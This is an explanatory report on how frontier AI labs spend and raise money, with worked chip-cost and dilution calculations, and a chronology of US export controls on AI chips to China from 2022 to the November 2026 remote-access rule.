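# How frontier AI labs are funded, and how they buy chips under export controls

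## What does a frontier AI lab spend its money on?

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, compete with them on much smaller budgets. A frontier lab's largest cost is compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. This requires specialised chips that are expensive and scarce, and American export controls bar Chinese buyers from some of them. A lab therefore has to raise money and also find chips it may lawfully use.

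### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running a model involves. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), and Nvidia is the largest seller. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, though the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the money and hardware behind AI. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three other companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in the same package as the processor. HBM now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

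A server is the machine that holds the chips, along with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. Nvidia's newer servers fill a whole cabinet, or rack. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes one with 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. The links between them are so fast that software can treat the chips as one pool. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network so that they can share a single job. The data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its transformers, cooling and backup power.

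Electricity limits how many chips a site can run, so the industry measures data centres in watts. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022.

### Three uses of compute

A frontier AI lab uses much of its computing power on research experiments, which include smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that are never released. A final training run then produces the model that the lab releases. The lab uses the rest of its computing power to serve customers. This is called inference, and it means running the finished model every time somebody asks it something.

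The cost of a model's final training run is a poor guide to a lab's budget, though public discussion of what a model cost usually covers only that run. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about 7% of the $6.8 billion total.

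Labs rarely publish these costs, so outsiders have to reconstruct them. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the probable size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip. For most other models the calculation starts from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

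The low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is a training run of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If it achieves a quarter of that in practice, the run needs 11.2 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. The main uncertainty in this method is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice. Denain and Wu allow anything from 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and the run would cost more than twice as much at 15% as at 35%.

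Final training runs also take a minority of research compute at far smaller companies. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Final runs might take a larger share at companies that follow the leaders, because followers can copy what has worked elsewhere and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax's share fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without the training of its video models. Three companies are too few to settle whether followers need fewer experiments, but they do show that one training run costs a small part of what a lab must spend to be able to do it.

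The balance also shifts as a lab gains customers. By 2025 OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between research and inference.

### What the accounts show

OpenAI's costs rose from $12.48 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025, against 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts published in journalist Ed Zitron's newsletter (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) divides the 2025 costs into $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue (which includes the cost of serving users), $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration.

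These headings don't separate compute from staff, because research and development includes both rented chips and researchers' pay. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, are a better guide to its compute spending. They came to roughly $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. That is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 is about triple its 2025 compute budget. Compute was therefore about half of OpenAI's total spending in 2025.

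OpenAI's headline loss for 2025, $38.5 billion, is a poor guide to its spending. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that about $30 billion of the loss was a one-off accounting charge from OpenAI's old corporate structure. Without that charge and other non-cash items, such as pay in shares, the loss was about $8 billion. Pay in shares is still a real expense, though. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that this loss excluded another $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

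Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing reports compute as a separate expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that amount for the first half of 2026, along with revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. These figures imply operating costs of about $17 billion, 53% of which went to compute.

Epoch AI breaks down the 2025 spending of three labs. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections.

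| Lab and period | Total spending | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% with "other" | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

Compute accounts for well over half of each lab's spending. Of the two Chinese labs, MiniMax spent nearly six dollars for each dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent nearly twelve.

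None of these accounts lists data as a separate expense. Payments for licensed text or human-written examples would fall under research or "other", while the cost of synthetic data is mostly compute. Electricity spending is also hard to see, because a lab that rents its chips pays for power as part of the rent, and only the chips' owner can see the amount.

### Buying, renting and depreciation

Capital spending buys things that last for years, such as servers and buildings. Operating costs are the recurring expenses of running a company, such as wages, electricity and rent. Buying chips is a large upfront capital expense, while renting them from a cloud company is a monthly operating cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips.

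Renting chips costs more per hour than owning them. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 chip costs $1.86 an hour for a very large cloud company that owns it and $4.00 for a retail customer who rents it. At the retail rate, renting 10,000 of them costs $350 million a year. Buying the racks for 10,000 chips, with networking and storage, would cost about $540 million at SemiAnalysis' figure of $3.9 million per rack. The rent would exceed that after about nineteen months. This comparison makes buying look better than it is, because an owner must also pay for a building and power, and large tenants get lower rates than retail customers. Still, a lab that is confident it will use its chips for several years has a reason to buy them if it can raise the money.

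In accounting, depreciation spreads the price of an asset over the years it is used. A $1 billion purchase with a five-year life appears as a cost of $200 million in each of those years, even though the buyer paid the full amount at the start. Companies must judge how long an asset's useful life will be. Microsoft, Google and Oracle use four to six years for AI servers, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, uses six, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026).

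Most chips still work after six years, but newer ones offer more performance per dollar. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Older chips can still serve users, at a price that depends on the newer chips available. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in early tests, Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, delivered five times the performance per dollar of the GB200. Those tests covered one model on engineering samples, and over the longer run performance per dollar has doubled only about every two and a half years. At either rate, a chip should earn less rent in its sixth year than in its first.

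### A cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a lab buys 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They come 72 to a rack, so the lab needs 139 racks. Data Gravity saw purchase orders from August 2026 at just under $5.0 million per rack, or about $69,000 per chip. Tom's Hardware cites an industry source's figure of $6 million to $6.5 million per rack, but purchase orders are better evidence.

In SemiAnalysis' figures, networking, storage and other equipment added $0.8 million to the cost of each older GB200 rack, and we assume the same amount here. Epoch AI estimates that the building and its electrical and cooling equipment cost $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. At 140 kilowatts per rack, the cluster draws 19.5 megawatts.

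| Up-front cost | Working | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 139 × $5.0 million | $695 million | 64% |
| Networking, storage, other | 139 × $0.8 million | $111 million | 10% |
| Building, power and cooling plant | 19.5 MW × $14 million | $272 million | 25% |
| Total | | $1,078 million | |

In Epoch AI's model of a typical American data centre, average load is 71% of the maximum, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. With these inputs, the power bill comes to $11.5 million a year. The model's other running costs, including maintenance and labour, bring the total to about $17.5 million.

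The hourly cost of a chip depends on how long the hardware lasts. The calculations below spread the cost of the building over an assumed fifteen years and leave out the cost of borrowing.

| | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, networking and storage, per year | $202 million | $134 million |
| Building, per year | $18 million | $18 million |
| Running costs, per year | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
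| Cost per chip-hour, always busy | $2.71 | $1.94 |
| Cost per chip-hour, busy 80% of the time | $3.38 | $2.42 |

Assuming the hardware lasts two years longer lowers the hourly cost by 28%, but the lab still pays the same cash upfront. Electricity is only 5% to 7% of the yearly total, so keeping the chips busy matters more than getting cheap power. The cost of capital matters far more than the power bill. If investors or lenders want a 10% annual return, the racks and networking alone cost about 60 cents more per chip-hour on either schedule. As a check, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company, which includes the cost of capital and presumably reflects volume discounts.

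### Paying before the revenue arrives

A lab that doesn't have a billion dollars to spare must raise the money. Equity is money a company raises by selling shares, which give investors part-ownership and which the company doesn't have to repay. Debt is money it borrows and must repay with interest, however well or badly the business does; some lenders take the chips as collateral. A valuation is the price of the whole company, based on the price of its newest shares. Dilution is the fall in existing owners' percentage stakes when the company issues new shares. Early in 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, or $852 billion after it. The new investors therefore got 122/852 of the company, about 14%, and an existing 10% stake fell to 8.6%.

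A frontier lab has to commit money early because a data centre needs a site, a grid connection, chips and memory, all of which take time to secure. The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, part of it on leases and power contracts for capacity that did not yet exist (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), but supply still fell short of demand. A lab that waits for customers before ordering hardware may therefore be unable to serve them. Once it has the hardware, it still has to run experiments, train the model and release it before the first customer pays.

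*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion a quarter. The contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep putting in money.

Labs have disagreed in public about how much of this risk to take. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that some rivals "pull the risk dial too far", evidently meaning OpenAI. OpenAI later presented its larger stock of compute to investors as an advantage, and Tae Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic has since bought compute heavily. Its compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter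 of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

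## Which chips have been barred from China, and when?

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips that fit within the limits, and the United States has then tightened the limits to block those chips too. China's government has also discouraged or blocked purchases of chips that the United States was willing to license. A Chinese lab therefore needs both governments to agree before it can import an American chip.

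### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. It keeps a list of goods with a technical description of each, and the entry for advanced AI chips has the code 3A090. A company must apply to BIS before shipping a chip that meets this description to a destination that requires a licence for it.

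The outcome of a licence application depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, so in practice the licence requirement is a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application against stated conditions and may well approve it. People who call a chip "banned" in China usually mean that it needs an export licence and that applications face a presumption of denial.

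BIS can impose a control with almost no warning. It can notify a single company by letter that a named product now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, also lets it issue general rules without consulting the public first.

The controls cover many goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS has authority over a foreign-made item if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use such equipment, so an advanced chip made there can need a BIS licence even if it never passes through the United States.

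These rules cover China because it belongs to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), while BIS names Macau separately. From October 2023 the controls also covered sales in other countries to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there.

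### Measuring a chip

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Their published speeds already include both operations, so TPP is the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

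The bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. A chip can process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels the speed advantage. An H100, for example, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, and both give a TPP of 15,832. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. BIS excludes the doubled speed that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.

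| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 600 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

TPP predicts a chip's training performance better than its inference performance. A chip serving users spends much of its time reading the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, and it is faster on some inference work. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and differs mainly in its larger, faster memory.

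### The first limits, 2022–2023

In late August 2022 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, and told its American rival AMD the same about the MI250. A general rule followed on 7 October. It covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, as BIS recounted in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and also chipmaking equipment. Without the equipment controls, China could have responded to a ban on purchases by making similar chips itself.

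Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its processing performance was at least 4,800, on the measure that BIS later named TPP, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 was just above the first limit and exactly on the second.

Nvidia could therefore keep selling chips of any power if it slowed the links between them. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It followed in 2023 with the H800, an H100 with its links cut to the same speed. Both kept the full TPP of the originals. Slower links hurt training, in which many chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can work around part of the loss. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy nearly all the computing power the rule was meant to deny them, and they ordered heavily.

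BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Density matters because a buyer could otherwise assemble a powerful system from many small chips, each below the TPP limit. A data-centre chip now fell under the main control if it had either:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
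- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A second band covered weaker chips, which needed either a licence or advance notice to BIS. It included chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A800 and H800 failed the new test. BIS had first allowed thirty days before the rule took effect, but within a week it told Nvidia to apply the restrictions immediately. In *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, BIS presented the 2023 changes as reinforcing the 2022 controls.

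Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the limit of 2,400. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, also just under the limit of 3.2. Nvidia left the links at full speed and gave the chip more memory bandwidth than the H100, since the new rule limited neither.

### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

On 2 December 2024, BIS tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment, which China needs to build its own AI chips. The new rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also extended BIS's authority over goods made outside the United States. The rule itself, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced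 Computing* (2024), set a memory limit low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. Nvidia could still sell the H20, because the limit applied to memory sold separately and the H20's memory was already part of the chip's package. The limit hurt Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which had relied on foreign HBM.

Chinese designers could also get AI chips from foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, by ordering through an intermediary and concealing the chip's purpose. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if, for instance, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer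 than 30 billion transistors.

The same month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *AI Diffusion Rule*. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, partly to stop them reaching China through other countries. Close allies were exempt if the buyer certified that it would not pass the chips on. For shipments above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before export, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Most other countries would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, through 2027, with additional chips allowed for approved operators. The rule also put the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, under export control for the first time.

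Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which arrived eighteen months later. Until then, the old text remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster notes that exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

### The H20: ban, return and revenue share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The requirement also applied to other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the two features that the TPP limits had not covered. Nvidia had built the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, so it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

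The ban lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences. In August, President Trump confirmed that, as a condition, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. No published regulation set out this revenue share. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

By then the obstacle was the Chinese government. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025 because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according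 to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, as reported in Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). The US still barred sales of the most advanced Blackwell chips to China.

### The H200 licences

After a summit with President Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just within these limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, while the B200 exceeds both.

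The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

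The rule covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese buyer has to enter the United States first, where it is subject to a 25% import tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, describes this tariff as part of the China arrangement. The tariff replaced the revenue share and is easier to defend legally, because the constitutional ban applies to taxes on exports.

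BIS still applied a presumption of denial to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company could hope for a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but not in Singapore. Some subsidiaries may have been buying better chips without a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May confirming that Blackwell sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence, and that Trump administration officials denied there had been a gap. The January rule supports the officials, because it already stated how BIS would review such sales. However, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had left enough confusion for sellers to think they didn't need a licence.

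### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese lab chips that Nvidia could not sell it.

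BIS closed much of this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once while BIS takes public comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

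The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It applies to the chips instead. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the number that crosses the line:

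| Chip | Working | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 | 334 |

A cluster of 757 H100s is small by the standards of a frontier lab. GPT-4o's final training run, at the low estimate of 11.2 million H100-hours, would take about twenty months on it. A cluster within the threshold is enough to run experiments, train smaller models and serve a modest number of users.

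Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning networked sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. A lab might rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to use them all for one large training run, which needs fast connections between the chips.

The control also applies to chips already in a data centre. If the operator starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence. Sellers also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign-made server. US controls normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but according to Morrison Foerster, this exemption is unavailable when somebody in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

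Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which gives operators that want to keep buying American chips a strong reason to comply. BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements. Morrison Foerster call those claims contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the positions BIS took in 2009 and 2014.

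BIS will consider licence applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The licence requirement also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users of shopping and social media sites, because BIS does not see the same security threat in them. An operator may find it hard to prove that a customer such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses the chips it rents only for recommender systems.

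The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This applies whoever the eventual user is. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not cover the control on remote access, so the American company would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

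The rule also narrows how foundries can overcome the January 2025 presumption. The effect depends on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

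### Nvidia's halt and Beijing's limits

On the same day, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that its forecast included no further sales. The chips were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

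In August, Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of that forecast.

Beijing's restrictions are the most likely explanation for the halt. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China's government limited H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

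The first of these figures fits Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s, enough for eight companies to get 10,000 each. The figure of 600,000 is harder to explain. At the same price, those chips would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. The January rule's cap would also have allowed that many only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s. Even if the true number is much lower, Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s than their government let in.

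### Congress and the defence bill

The executive branch imposed all of these restrictions and can reverse them as quickly as it reversed the H20 ban. By early December 2026, Congress was close to putting a restriction into law. Its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months. The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling by having exporters verify where their chips are, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

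The House's version of the defence bill included all three by 8 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that Congress would probably pass them within days. Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, so the AI Overwatch Act would change little for Chinese buyers at first. It would mainly stop a president from licensing Blackwell sales the way Trump licensed H200 sales.

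### The rules in order

| Date | Rule or decision | Chips stopped | Chips still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US letters to Nvidia and AMD | A100, H100, MI250 | Weaker chips |
| October 2022 | US limits on performance (4,800) and link speed (600 GB/s) combined | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | US limits on TPP and performance density | A800, H800 | H20 |
| December 2024 | US controls on high-bandwidth memory | HBM sold separately | H20, including its memory |
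| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, abandoned in May 2025 | None, because BIS never enforced it | H20 |
| April 2025 | US letter to Nvidia | H20 | Chips with less memory bandwidth and slower links |
| July–August 2025 | US licences for the H20, with a 15% revenue share | Blackwell chips remain barred | H20, by licence |
| July–September 2025 | Chinese pressure on companies not to buy | H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, in large part | Chinese chips |
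| January 2026 | US case-by-case review, with a 25% tariff | B200 and others above 21,000 TPP or 6,500 GB/s | H200, MI325X, by licence |
| May 2026 | US guidance on foreign subsidiaries | Blackwell chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | H200 in China, by licence |
| During 2026 | Chinese limits on H200 imports | Most H200s | About 10,000 each for several large companies |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access | Unlicensed chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies above 12,000,000 TPP | Smaller rentals, recommender systems, and H200s by licence, though Nvidia had stopped shipping them |

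## How do private labs raise money?

Most independent labs begin by selling shares to venture investors. Later they may sell shares to the cloud companies that supply their chips, or to the public through a stock exchange. Google DeepMind and the AI teams at Meta, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent don't raise money this way, because their parent companies pay for compute with profits from their other businesses.

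### How a venture round works

A venture fund buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them for much more. In a funding round, the lab and its main new investor agree on a pre-money valuation, which is the company's value before the new money arrives. Dividing this by the number of existing shares gives the price per share. If a lab has 100 million shares and a pre-money valuation of $900 million, each share costs $9. An investor who puts in $100 million gets 11.1 million new shares, or 10% of the company, which is now worth $1 billion.

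Investors judge a lab with little revenue by its staff, its models and the prices of similar companies. No formula sets the valuation, and investors' estimates can change quickly. Anthropic sold shares in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money, and listed nine months later at about $1.5 trillion. Even two companies that know the business well can disagree. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon and Anthropic recorded values $15.7 billion apart for the same Anthropic notes.

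Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that founders' and employees' shares lack. The main one is the liquidation preference, the right to get the investment back first if the company is sold. If the lab above later sells for $300 million, a 10% stake would be worth $30 million, but the preference entitles the investor to the $100 million it invested. If the lab sells for $5 billion, the investor does better by converting to ordinary shares and taking 10%, or $500 million.

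Preferred shares often also protect against a later fall in the share price, by letting the holder convert at a lower price and so get more ordinary shares. The usual formula is:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

Here A is the number of existing shares, B is the number the new investors would have bought at the old price, and C is the number they actually buy. Preferred shares can also carry voting and veto rights.

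A venture fund has to return money to its own investors, such as pension funds and university endowments. It typically lasts about ten years and can sometimes be extended by a year or two. Its managers buy shares in the early years and must turn them into cash before the fund ends. Labs don't pay dividends, so the fund needs a buyer for its shares. It can sometimes sell them to another investor, but for every investor to cash out, the whole company must be sold or listed on a stock market. Hardly any company could afford to buy a leading lab, so the usual plan is a listing.

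### Dilution when costs outrun the valuation

How much a round dilutes the existing owners depends on the share of the company that the lab sells:

share sold = money raised ÷ (pre-money valuation + money raised)

Suppose a lab needs $2 billion for compute in its first year and twice as much each year after that. It has almost no revenue, so it sells shares once a year to cover the whole bill. Its pre-money valuation starts at $20 billion and rises 50% a year.

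| Year | Money raised ($bn) | Valuation before ($bn) | Valuation after ($bn) | Share sold | Original owners' stake | Value of that stake ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 11.8% | 80.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 15.1% | 68.1% | 36.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 67.5 | 83.5 | 19.2% | 55.1% | 46.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 101.3 | 133.3 | 24.0% | 41.8% | 55.7 |
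| 6 | 64 | 151.9 | 215.9 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 63.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 227.8 | 355.8 | 36.0% | 18.8% | 67.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 341.7 | 597.7 | 42.8% | 10.8% | 64.4 |

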